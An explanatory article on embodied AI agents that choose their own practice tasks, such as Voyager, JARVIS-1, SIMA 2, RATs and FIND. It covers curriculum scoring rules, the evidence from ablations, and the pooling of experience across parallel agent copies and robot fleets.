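# Embodied agents that set their own tasks: how they improve, how they fail and how they are tested

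## What these agents are and the cycle they repeat

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it. Examples include a robot arm that folds laundry and a program that plays a video game by looking at the screen and pressing keys. A chatbot that answers questions about laundry is not an embodied agent, because it doesn't act in either kind of world. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) emphasizes the closed loop between perceiving and acting, which systems that work on fixed data lack. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) says the agent should also learn from the results of its actions.

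Most embodied agents practise tasks that people choose for them. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, to choose the tasks instead. The resulting agents pick their own tasks, attempt them, judge the results and keep something from each attempt.

An agent's policy is the part that turns observations into actions. In recent agents this is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt. For a game-playing agent, it consists of the video frames and the matching key presses and mouse movements. A curriculum is the sequence of tasks an agent practises on. *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses "lifelong learning" to mean learning new tasks while still completing the existing ones.

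### What an open world leaves unsettled

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an agent by trial and error, adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Chess and Atari games have a built-in reward. In Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools and build in a world of cube-shaped blocks, and *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that the game has no set goal or storyline. A player can spend an afternoon making a diamond sword or building a chicken farm, and the rules don't rank one above the other.

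Before an agent can practise, something has to decide what it should attempt and how to tell whether the attempt worked. The SIMA Team write that reinforcement learning largely avoided both questions until recently. People can answer them. For some of SIMA 2's training data, one participant watched a game and called out instructions while another played. For tasks that no program could check, five raters watched each video and voted on whether the agent had succeeded. This works, but every new game needs more people and more hours. Agents that set their own tasks use models instead. A task setter proposes or selects the next task, and a judge decides whether or how well an attempt met it.

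### Self-Instruct, the precedent in text

Language researchers had already automated task writing. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to follow instructions without paying people to write tens of thousands of examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. Their program then repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and prompted GPT-3 to add new ones.

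GPT-3 also wrote the inputs and the answers. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, then a matching input, because starting with the input gave lopsided data. For a task about spotting grammar errors, for example, it mostly produced grammatical sentences. Simple filters discarded any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, anything about images or graphs, and pairs of examples that gave different answers to the same input. The rest joined the pool, which grew to about 52,000 instructions. Training GPT-3 on this material raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8.

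That procedure doesn't check whether the answers are right. One of the researchers reviewed 200 samples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and only 54% of the samples were valid in every part. The training still worked, and the team suggests this may be because even flawed answers usually had the right format or were partly correct. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the developers of Alpaca, a later instruction-following model, used Self-Instruct to generate the questions but took the answers from a different OpenAI model.

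GPT-3 could write a question and its answer in either order, starting from nothing, but an embodied agent has to act in a world to complete its tasks. A model connected to Minecraft can write the task "mine iron ore", but the agent then has to reach the ore with a tool that can break it. Whether a task is possible therefore depends on where the agent is and what it carries, so the task setter needs that information. Attempts also take time and change the world. For example, wood used to make a useless item is no longer available for other tasks.

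Acting in a world produces evidence that the model did not make up. If a plan for making a pickaxe is bad, the agent gets no pickaxe, however well the plan reads, and a judge with access to the inventory can detect the failure.

### Voyager, JARVIS-1 and SIMA 2

Wang, Xie and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft through short JavaScript programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes these programs, which call ready-made functions for walking, mining and crafting. Voyager reads the state of the game as text and receives no images of the screen. GPT-4's weights stay fixed, while Voyager adds programs that worked to a growing library.

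JARVIS-1 also plays Minecraft, but it works from the screen image and status information such as the inventory. A language model makes the plans, and a separate controller operates the mouse and keyboard, except for crafting and smelting, which use direct commands. JARVIS-1's weights also stay fixed during practice, and it keeps a memory of successful plans.

SIMA 2 plays various commercial 3D games and scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates playable worlds. It sees only video frames and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its policy is a version of Google's Gemini model, and here the weights do change, because the team retrains the agent on its own scored attempts.

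"Setting its own tasks" describes each of these systems as a whole rather than any single part. Voyager uses separate prompts to propose a task, write the code and check the outcome. SIMA 2 practises using three models, one to set tasks, one to act and one to score. People still write the purpose, and the system chooses tasks within it. Voyager's task prompt gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and the SIMA Team told their task setter to favour skills that move the game forward.

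### One turn of the cycle

Minecraft's tools form a sequence that players call the technology tree. A player can break a tree trunk for wood with bare hands, but needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, a stone pickaxe to collect iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to collect diamond. JARVIS-1 completed on average 89% of its wood tasks and 89% of its stone tasks, but only 35% of its iron tasks and 9% of its diamond tasks, even though nearly all the tasks above the wood level began with an iron axe in the inventory. According to Wang, Cai and colleagues, a skilled person needs over 20 minutes to get a diamond pickaxe.

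Suppose an agent stands in a forest with nothing. The task setter receives a description of its surroundings and inventory, with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed, and proposes "craft a wooden pickaxe". (The sample answer in Voyager's prompt starts smaller still, with a single log.) The agent now needs a plan, and the game's recipes dictate most of it:

| Step | Uses up | Inventory afterwards |
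|---|---|---|
| Chop trees | nothing | 3 logs |
| Craft planks | 3 logs | 12 planks |
| Craft sticks | 2 planks | 10 planks, 4 sticks |
| Craft a crafting table | 4 planks | 6 planks, 4 sticks, crafting table |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe |

Suppose the first attempt stops one row early. The judge checks the inventory, which holds six planks, four sticks and a crafting table but no pickaxe. The prompt for Voyager's judge includes this case as a worked example, with a verdict of failure and advice to use the crafting table, three planks and two sticks. Voyager passes such advice and any error messages from the game back to GPT-4, which revises the program. If the task still hasn't succeeded after four rounds, the system records it as failed and asks for another.

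On the second attempt the agent has the pickaxe, and the system stores what worked. Voyager stores the program itself, with a description so that the agent can find it again. JARVIS-1 stores the task, the plan and the situation in which the plan succeeded, and several copies of the agent can practise at once and add to the same memory. SIMA 2 keeps scored trajectories. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a bank of self-generated experience used to train the next generation of the agent.

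The task setter then reassesses what the agent can do. A stone pickaxe requires three cobblestones and two sticks. The agent now has a tool that can mine cobblestone, and it has exactly two sticks left if it used no more than the recipe required. "Craft a stone pickaxe" was impossible a few minutes ago but is now a sensible next task.

Minecraft suits this cycle unusually well. The tree largely determines which tasks make sense next, and many of its steps end with an object that a judge can check for. People have also written a great deal about the game, so a language model may already know the recipes, which helps a lot. When Wang, Cai and colleagues tried Llama 2 70B, an openly available model that knew little about Minecraft, as JARVIS-1's planner, it did poorly, especially on long tasks. The much smaller 13B version performed about as well as ChatGPT after the team trained it on Minecraft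 text. An agent in an obscure game or a robot in a home kitchen starts with less knowledge of this kind.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

Papers on these agents use "self-improvement" to mean quite different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that deals mainly with robots, sorts these meanings by what changed and whether the change persists after a reset.

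An agent can improve within a single attempt. Voyager's judge reports the missing pickaxe, GPT-4 repairs the program, and the agent completes the task. If the system didn't save the repair, it would have to work it out again on the next attempt.

An agent can also keep an ability for later attempts. Once the pickaxe program is in its library, Voyager can call it in a new world. Retraining can also keep an ability, by storing it in the agent's weights.

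The most ambitious meaning is that the agent changes the procedure by which it learns. Han and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that is learning to grasp. If the robot updates its grasping policy from failed attempts, it has gained an ability. If the system notices that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it samples or scores experience, and uses the changed method in later training, it has altered the process that produces abilities. They write the two kinds of update as

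$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the learner at round $t$ (its policy, predictive models and skills), $D_t$ is the experience available in that round, and $\varphi_t$ is the improver (the procedures that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and decide which to accept). The left-hand equation gives a new learner, and the right-hand one gives a new improver, which governs the next round of learning. In ordinary training, people fix these procedures in advance, so $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$.

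By this standard, Voyager and SIMA 2 both retain abilities, but neither, as published, rewrites its own learning method. Their curricula get harder, and SIMA 2's task setter can steer practice towards weak skills when it receives evaluation results. But Han and colleagues note that a fixed generator can propose increasingly hard problems simply because its inputs change. They point to ENPIRE as a system closer to the ambitious meaning, which lets an AI agent revise the programs that develop a robot's policy.

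The distinction between recovering within an attempt and retaining an ability also helps in interpreting results. JARVIS-1 obtained a diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of runs within 20 minutes of play and in 12.5% within 60 minutes. Wang, Cai and colleagues take this increase as a sign that the agent keeps improving its skills, but the rate cannot fall over time, because a run that has succeeded stays in the count. The increase does show that JARVIS-1 recovers well within an attempt. When its pickaxe broke, it made a new one, while a rival agent that did not cope with this barely gained from the extra time (2.5% to 3%). A separate experiment gives better evidence of a retained ability, since success rates rose as the memory filled with plans from earlier practice.

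Researchers do not agree on terminology. Feng and colleagues classify changes to a model's parameters as adaptation. They reserve "self-evolving" for agents that change the system behind the behaviour, including how it organises memory, formulates tasks and builds its body, and they say that no existing system does all of this. They would call retraining SIMA 2 adaptation, whereas Han and colleagues would call it a lasting gain. A revised learning procedure can be worse than the old one, so a claim that the revision helped needs its own test, in which both procedures start with the same learner and the same budget.

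## Choosing the next task

An agent that has just made its first wooden pickaxe could try almost anything next. Chopping another log would teach it nothing new, and an attempt to mine diamond would fail and teach it little. Making a stone pickaxe is a better choice because it is new to the agent but within its ability. The task setter has to keep finding tasks like this, and the right task changes as the agent does.

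Some task setters choose from a fixed list, called a task pool, and others let a language model write tasks freely. They can base the choice on a measured success rate, how fast that rate is rising, recent failures, a person's stated purpose, or a language model's judgment. Most systems combine several of these.

### Fixed lists and free invention

When tasks come from a pool, people can check in advance that every task is possible, that the judge can detect success and that no task is dangerous. The agent also attempts the same task repeatedly, so the system can track its success rate on that task. However, the agent only practises tasks that someone thought to list.

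A language model that writes its own tasks can respond to whatever the agent finds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one such robot system, AutoRT (2024), in which language models proposed tasks, a written "robot constitution" served as a filter, and 53 robots collected about 77,000 episodes over seven months. But a language model can also propose impossible tasks. In Voyager, GPT-4 occasionally asked for a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. A newly written task also has no record of past attempts, so the system has to estimate its difficulty some other way.

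A compromise is to let a model invent tasks and then keep them fixed. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), an AI agent has seven and a half minutes per robot task to study three to eight recordings of it, work out which manipulation skills it needs, and build a simulated task for practising them. People check that the simulated task measures what it should, and the set of tasks then stays fixed during practice. This is less flexible, because the agent can't add a task when it gets stuck, but it ensures that scores don't rise because the task definitions became easier.

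### Measuring difficulty

Suppose the agent has tried a task many times and succeeded in a fraction p of its attempts. A common way to score the task's value for practice is

$$p(1-p).$$

A task that the agent completes 2% of the time scores 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. The score peaks at 0.25 for a task it completes 50% of the time, and is about 0.02 again at 98%. A nearly hopeless task and a nearly mastered one therefore score equally low.

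A success rate of 0.5 is useful because it makes it most likely that, in two attempts at a task, the agent succeeds once and fails once. A learning method can then compare what worked with what didn't, which it can't do with two identical failures. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed pair is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only about 4% at p = 0.02 or 0.98.

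However, p(1 − p) measures only how uncertain the outcome is, and practice can't reduce some kinds of uncertainty. For example, a game might hide a diamond in one of two identical chests and shuffle them before every attempt. An agent whose task is to open the right chest first will succeed half the time no matter how much it practices, so the task will always earn the maximum score of 0.25.

Learning progress avoids this trap by looking at change. A simple version subtracts an earlier success rate from a recent one:

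$$\text{learning progress} = p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{earlier}}.$$

For the chests, this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The table compares the two scores on four tasks with invented success rates. It also includes the failure rate, 1 − p, which a task setter can use to focus practice on tasks the agent often fails.

| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | p(1 − p) | 1 − p | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
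| Mine a diamond | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chop a log | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Open the right chest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only learning progress distinguishes the pickaxe task from the chest task. An agent that prioritized tasks it fails at would try for the diamond first, which is fine if it can learn to get the diamond but otherwise wastes its attempts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also distinguishes predicting failure, which identifies where a policy is weak, from estimating learning progress, which identifies where another attempt is likely to change what the policy can do.

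The main problem with learning progress is noise. Suppose a system compares the last 20 attempts at the chest task with the 20 before them, and the true success rate hasn't changed. The standard error of the measured change is about 16 percentage points, so the system will often measure a large improvement or decline anyway. With 200 attempts in each group, the standard error falls to 5 points. That many attempts may be practical in a fast simulator, but they take a robot arm days. Learning progress is also zero for any task the agent has never completed, whether the task is impossible or the agent lacks only one tool.

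*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a different measure, under which a task is worth practising when its reward is high and the robot's current success is far below what it could reach. This rules out the chests, because an agent that guesses right half the time is already doing as well as anything could. It also rules out impossible tasks, whose reachable success is zero. However, somebody or something has to estimate the reachable success, and for a new task that is close to the original question.

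### From measured progress to a sense of what is interesting

These ideas are older than language models. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces them to research on children's play and to developmental robotics, where researchers built robots that chose their own goals based on how novel the goals were or how much the robots were improving at them.

Goal GAN (2018) brought the idea of intermediate difficulty to reinforcement learning. It trains a neural network, called the generator, to propose goals that the current policy reaches only some of the time. POET (2019) generates whole environments instead of goals. It keeps a growing population of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that is learning to cross it, and adds a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing agents. Researchers also began to call agents that invent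 and pursue their own goals "autotelic", and a 2022 survey by Colas and colleagues collected the methods for building them.

When there are many possible tasks, an agent that chooses them by learning progress can get stuck on trivial variations. A robot can learn to move a cup one centimetre to the left, then two, then three, and make measurable progress each time without becoming any more useful. OMNI (2023) adds a "model of interestingness", a language model that draws on the human writing it was trained on to filter out tasks that are learnable but boring. A large task space also leaves the agent with too few measurements of its progress on each task. MAGELLAN (2025) addresses this by training a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress from the description of a goal, so that attempts at one goal also inform its estimates for related ones.

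The SIMA Team cite OMNI when they describe a task setter for SIMA 2 that favours tasks likely to bring learning progress. Wang, Xie and colleagues compare Voyager's curriculum to novelty search, a method that rewards an agent for doing something different from what it did before.

### What Voyager's prompt contains

Voyager's prompt to GPT-4 includes the overall aim and the lists of completed and failed tasks. It also includes what the agent carries and wears, its health, hunger and position, the contents of any chests it has opened, the nearby blocks and creatures, the terrain and the time of day.

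Eight rules follow. The next task should not be too hard, since the agent may lack the resources or skills. It should also be "novel and interesting", and the agent should repeat a task only when it needs more materials for something harder. GPT-4 must reason about the agent's progress, then name a single task in a fixed format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". GPT-4 must not ask for a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring.

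Another rule excludes every task that involves placing, building, planting or trading. Voyager receives no images, so its judge would have difficulty confirming, for example, that four torches are in the right places. The judge's limits therefore narrow the curriculum before any practice begins, excluding whole areas of Minecraft that people enjoy, such as building a house.

At first, GPT-4 receives only part of this information in its prompt, namely a short inventory and the agent's equipment, nearby blocks and position. The prompt adds creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven and the terrain after ten. After fifteen, it adds health, hunger, the time of day and questions about Minecraft that GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, has written and answered. Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced this schedule so that the agent would begin with basic skills and move on to more varied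 ones.

GPT-4 has to infer the agent's ability from the two lists and what it has learned about the game, because the prompt contains no success rates or formula. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

To test how much Voyager's curriculum matters, Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced it with random draws from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, each draw setting the next task. The agent discovered 93% fewer different items. The full system found 63 within 160 rounds of prompting, so a 93% drop would leave about four.

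This number is striking, but random choice is a weak baseline. It keeps proposing tasks like "obtain a diamond sword" to an agent with an empty inventory, which has little use for them. The result shows that order matters a great deal in a world where every tool depends on an earlier one, but not that finding a good order requires GPT-4. A short program that read the recipes and proposed any new item whose ingredients were at hand might also have done well, but the experiment didn't test one.

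The team also tested a curriculum written by people, with ten steps from mining three logs to mining one diamond. The agent discovered fewer different items with it than with GPT-4's curriculum, but a ten-step route to a diamond wasn't meant to lead to many discoveries. Wang, Xie and colleagues make the fairer criticism that a fixed list doesn't take the agent's current situation into account.

### JARVIS-1 and its pool

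In each round, JARVIS-1 prompts a language model to consider the agent's current abilities and then choose tasks from a fixed list. The model chooses several at once because many copies of the agent practise in parallel. Wang, Cai and colleagues call this self-instruct, after the method for generating new language tasks, although JARVIS-1 only picks existing ones. They found that the resulting curriculum roughly followed the technology tree from wood upwards, even though the model didn't use measured success rates.

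They then compared three versions of the agent, which practised on a curriculum chosen by the model, a curriculum written by people, and a random curriculum, respectively. Each version practised for four epochs, or passes through the tasks, and stored its experience in memory. The test was to make a diamond pickaxe within 60 minutes of play. The version with the model's curriculum needed the fewest steps and had the highest success rate at the end.

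This is better evidence than Voyager's ablation in one respect, because all three agents faced the same clear goal after the same amount of practice. But the comparison covers only one task, and Wang, Cai and colleagues plot success over time without reporting how much the result would vary if the practice were repeated. Making a diamond pickaxe also requires working through most of the technology tree, so the task suits a curriculum that follows the same tree. A test on cooking or decorating might have ranked the three agents differently.

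The comparison also can't show that a model invents better practice tasks than people do, because the pool existed before the model saw it. If all three versions went through the same pool, as the team's description suggests, they differed mainly in task order. Order could matter, since a stored plan for an iron pickaxe helps with a diamond one, but a benefit from ordering would be a narrower finding than "model-generated curricula are best".

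### SIMA 2's live task setter

SIMA 2's task setter is a Gemini model that writes instructions while the game is running. The SIMA Team prompts it to set tasks that the agent can probably achieve from the current state, and it can change the task as the agent moves around. The team can change the overall mix of tasks that the agent practises by editing this prompt, so SIMA 2 is the simplest of these systems to steer towards a purpose.

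The main experiment used ASKA, a Viking village-building game that was not part of SIMA 2's earlier training. The task setter was meant to favour gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. It also had access to the agent's evaluation scores, which showed that the agent was initially bad at using ASKA's crafting menu. This menu looks quite different from those in the training games. The task setter gave the agent extra practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

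To test what the agent had learned from practice, people then gave it step-by-step instructions for advancing through ASKA's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

An agent that practises whatever it finds novel may become very good at things nobody wants. A person who knows what the agent is for can prevent that by stating its purpose in one sentence. But *SIMA 2* doesn't compare this task setter with any other. In a separate experiment, the agent practised a fixed set of ASKA tasks. Its scores were successful on fewer than a quarter of them at first and on all of them by the end. So practice helps in ASKA whether or not a model chooses the tasks. Measuring how much the choice of tasks adds would take another experiment, with the same amount of practice on tasks from a fixed list or a random draw.

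The evaluation results come from another Gemini model that scores videos of the agent. If that model consistently misjudges some skill, the task setter will set the wrong tasks for the agent to practise.

### Playing before there is a job to do

Two robot studies from 2026 choose tasks using an explicit score instead of a language model's judgment, and both include comparisons that test the choice of tasks. Zhang, Ge and colleagues built RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a system that controls a robot by writing Python programs. Before anyone assigns it a task, it spends 50 rounds playing in a simulator, choosing its own tasks and saving useful code.

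In each round, a language model receives the scene, the saved skills and recent attempts, and proposes several tasks. Its instructions encourage it to change one thing about a task that worked, and to try something simpler or different after a failure. A formula then ranks the proposals by the product of two numbers.

The first number measures novelty. For each combination of an object and a skill that the task requires, the system counts n earlier attempts and computes

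$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}},$$

then takes the average. A combination that the robot has never tried scores 1. After three attempts it scores 0.5, and after 99 it scores 0.1.

The second number is 4r(1 − r), the difficulty score from above rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because a new task has no success rate yet, r is an average over the skills it requires. For each skill, the system uses the lower end of a range of plausible success rates (the Wilson bound), which stays low until the evidence builds up. With raw success rates, a skill that worked on its only attempt would look perfect.

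Zhang and colleagues publish the full record of one choice, from the fifteenth round of play in a simulated house. The model proposed five tasks, all of them completely novel, so only difficulty separated them:

| Proposed task | Estimated r | 4r(1 − r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the cabinet's top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 | not chosen |
| Pull the half-open drawer further out | 0.90 | 0.36 | not chosen |
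| Lift the tissue box | 0.1933 | 0.6236 | chosen |
| Put the black cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 | not chosen |
| Pick up the black cloth | none | none | ruled out, as the simulator setup did not support it |

The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses, a raw rate of about 0.42, but the cautious estimate was only 0.1933 because there had been so few attempts. No saved skill matched the task of putting the cloth in the drawer, so that task received a default estimate of 0.05. The robot then tried to lift the tissue box and failed all four times. The failures showed that the gripper was missing the centre of the box, and the system drafted a helper program to correct this.

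The record also shows that such estimates can be rough. The system estimated its ability to pull the drawer open at 0.90, based on figures for related skills that included just opening the gripper. In later tests, the robot completed only 20% of its opening tasks, compared with 73% of its closing tasks. Those tests used different furniture in different houses, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.90 looks far too high. Because the formula counted drawer opening as nearly mastered, the system passed over a skill that needed a lot of practice.

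A task whose outcome depends on chance can score highly under 4r(1 − r), just as it can under p(1 − p), even though the robot can't learn it. RATs partly avoids this problem because the novelty score falls with every attempt. The robot would eventually stop choosing the two chests because it had tried them so often, but it would never detect that they couldn't be learned.

To see whether this choice of tasks helps, Zhang and colleagues compared it with no play and with 50 rounds of random tasks. They tested the saved skills on 60 new tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They gave the skills to CaP-Agent0, a simpler program-writing agent, and, in separate tests, to the full RATs system, which has its own planning and checking.

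| Practice before the test | CaP-Agent0 | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| No play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the formula | 32.3% | 44.3% |

This is the most informative comparison of task choice among these systems, because the random version played for the same number of rounds and saved skills in the same way. Choosing tasks by the formula added 7.6 points over random play for the simpler agent and 6 points for the full system. The study's headline gain of 20.6 points also includes the effect of better planning and checking, which contributed more than play did.

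The 7.6-point gain comes from 600 attempts per condition and is nearly three times its standard error, assuming the attempts are independent. The 6-point gain is weaker evidence because it comes from 300 attempts per condition and has a standard error of about 4 points. The benefit also varied by type of test. With CaP-Agent0, the chosen tasks raised average success on tests of handling different objects from 24% to 49%, but random play did slightly better on the spatial tests (26% against 21%). This may well be because a novelty score that counts objects and skills steers the robot towards varied objects but does little for its spatial understanding, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

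Play uses computing time that an agent could instead spend on extra retries during the test. Zhang and colleagues compared the two uses. Fifty rounds of play took about 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Spread over the 60 test tasks, that would be enough to raise CaP-Agent0's limit from 10 turns per task to about 15. CaP-Agent0 scored 26.0% with 15 turns, compared with 32.3% with 10 turns and the skills from play. In a breakdown of ten rounds, proposing tasks took only 1.9% of the tokens, while diagnosing failures took about 40%.

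The skills also carried over to other settings. In RoboSuite, a simulator that the system had never played in, they raised CaP-Agent0's success from 40.3% to 49.1%. A physical robot succeeded at picking up a cube or placing it in a bowl in 31 of 80 attempts with the skills and 24 of 80 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second physical test, which involved swapping two cubes and closing a drawer, skills from play in the simulated house raised the number of successes from 2 to 15 in 60 attempts. None of these transfer tests included skills from random play, so the results support playing in general but don't show whether the formula chose tasks well.

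### Practising what the robot fails at

In robot learning, a person usually has to put everything back after each attempt. FIND, the system described in *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead leaves the table as it is and looks for something useful to practise there. If the last attempt left a cube in a bowl, the robot can practise taking it out.

FIND chooses from a pool of eight tasks that form four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a stand and removing it. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at the table and determines which tasks are possible. The version in the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was right in 96 of 100 test scenes. FIND then weights each possible task by its recent failure rate:

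$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\ \text{possible}} w_j}.$$

Here p̂ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at the task, and P(i) is the chance that the robot practises task i next. If three tasks have recent success rates of 90%, 50% and 30%, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, so FIND picks them about 8%, 38% and 54% of the time. The small constant ε ensures that a mastered task still has some chance of being picked, so the system can detect whether the robot is starting to forget it. Before the robot has practised, the success rates come from test runs of the untrained robot.

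The robot is an arm with a gripper, controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. That model stays fixed, and FIND trains a small additional network that corrects its movements. Across five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, with people scoring 800 attempts at each checkpoint. In one typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to step in 30 times, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

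When Fang and colleagues removed the weighting by failure rate, the robot improved markedly more slowly. They show this in learning curves but don't quantify the final difference. Since everything else stayed the same, this is decent evidence that favoring tasks the robot often fails works better than ignoring failure rates, at least for these eight tasks.

The rule 1 − p works here because of how people built the pool. As the table of scores showed, it gives the most weight to tasks that always fail, so an impossible task would get more practice than any other. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the robot can already do every task some of the time, and by keeping the list short and fixed. They would like future versions to discover new tasks, but such a system would need a way to tell hard tasks from impossible ones. FIND was also never compared with p(1 − p) or with learning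 progress. In that typical run each task got 57 attempts on average, so a measure of learning progress that compared two groups of 20 attempts would have needed most of the session to produce its first estimate.

None of these rules accounts for the time an attempt takes, which is substantial on a real robot. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a low-cost arm that practises alone and logs the time of every attempt. In its first session, failed attempts took up over half of the time the arm spent carrying out tasks. Across all sessions, about a quarter of the robot's time went to returning to its starting position and locating objects, whatever the task. Two tasks with the same failure rate can therefore differ a lot in value if one takes ten seconds and the other takes two minutes. Retries right after a failure succeeded as often as other attempts, so a recent failure was no reason to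 switch tasks on that robot. The team plans to test a scheduler that weighs how much the robot will learn from each attempt against how long the attempt will take.

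## Running many copies and pooling their experience

An agent learns only from the attempts it makes, and a single agent makes one attempt at a time. In a game or simulator, a team can get more attempts by running more copies of the agent, each in its own world. With robots, the team has to buy more machines, and researchers call the group a fleet. The copies pool what they learn in a shared memory or in the weights of a shared policy.

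### JARVIS-1's parallel rounds

JARVIS-1 practises in rounds. Wang, Cai and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A language model selects a batch of tasks from the pool.
2. The system sends these tasks to several agents, which have the same memory but play in different Minecraft worlds.
3. The agents plan and attempt their tasks, and the system collects their experience in one central memory.
4. When the agents have finished the whole batch, the next round begins with a new selection of tasks.
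5. Practice stops once the memory reaches a set size.

After four passes through the tasks, the memory held 425 successful trajectories. The experiments vary how full the memory is, but not how many agents filled it.

Wang, Cai and colleagues liken these rounds to speculative execution, citing a 2023 method by Leviathan and colleagues for speeding up language models. In that method, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing one token at a time. This saves time when the guesses are correct and wastes only some computing when they are wrong. Similarly, JARVIS-1 guesses a batch of tasks that it may be ready for, and its copies find out in parallel which ones work, whereas an agent practising alone would try one task and see the result before choosing the next.

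The comparison is loose, though. The language-model method discards everything after the first wrong guess, so its output is as good as the slow method's. JARVIS-1 keeps every success in the batch, even though it chose each task without using the results of the others.

### What extra copies can speed up

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. If n copies attempt it independently, the chance of at least one success is

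$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one of eight copies succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. One agent that makes eight attempts in a row has the same chance but takes eight times as long. Both approaches average 0.8 successes per eight attempts, so running copies saves time but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

Running several copies at once can even take more attempts in total. An agent working alone needs ten attempts on average to get its first success, and can then stop. Eight copies working in full rounds need about 1.8 rounds on average, or 14 attempts, because the other copies finish the round even if one has already succeeded.

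An agent working alone can also learn from each failure before it tries again. If every failure raised its success rate by ten percentage points, starting from 10%, then four attempts in a row would produce at least one success about 70% of the time, compared with about 57% for eight simultaneous attempts at 10% each.

Running more copies doesn't help when each task needs the result of the one before. Suppose that making a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe takes ten minutes each, so one agent needs half an hour to get the iron pickaxe. Giving each task to a different copy saves no time, because the copy assigned the iron pickaxe must first make the other two. It can't use a stone pickaxe from a copy in another world, but it can use that copy's plan for making one, which is why JARVIS-1's copies share plans.

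The 57% figure also depends on the copies failing independently, which is unlikely when they have the same model and memory. Given the same task, they will often write much the same plan. Suppose the model's plan is right 20% of the time, and a right plan works in half of all worlds. A single copy then succeeds 10% of the time, as before. But if all eight copies follow the same plan, the group almost always fails when that plan is wrong, so the chance of at least one success is only about 20%, slightly more than for two independent copies.

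Running the copies in different worlds therefore protects against bad luck with the terrain, but not against a mistake the copies share. A system can reduce repetition by giving the copies different tasks, as JARVIS-1 does, or by having them try different methods.

### Sharing without spreading mistakes

JARVIS-1's rule of finishing the whole batch is simple, but it makes fast copies wait for slow ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues allow about 10 minutes of play for a wooden tool in their tests and 30 for a diamond one. If a batch mixed the two, a copy making a wooden tool could be idle for most of the round.

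*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) estimates how much practice a large fleet loses when robots wait for one another. Up to 96 robots trained a shared policy, and each began its next attempt as soon as it was ready. The team then replayed the log of one day's practice as if every policy update had to wait for one attempt from each robot. The fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts. Replacing the pauses caused by breakdowns with pauses of typical length raised the figure only to 42%, so breakdowns explain little of the loss. Replacing every pause in this way raised it to 78%, and the remaining loss came from differences in how long attempts and typical pauses lasted.

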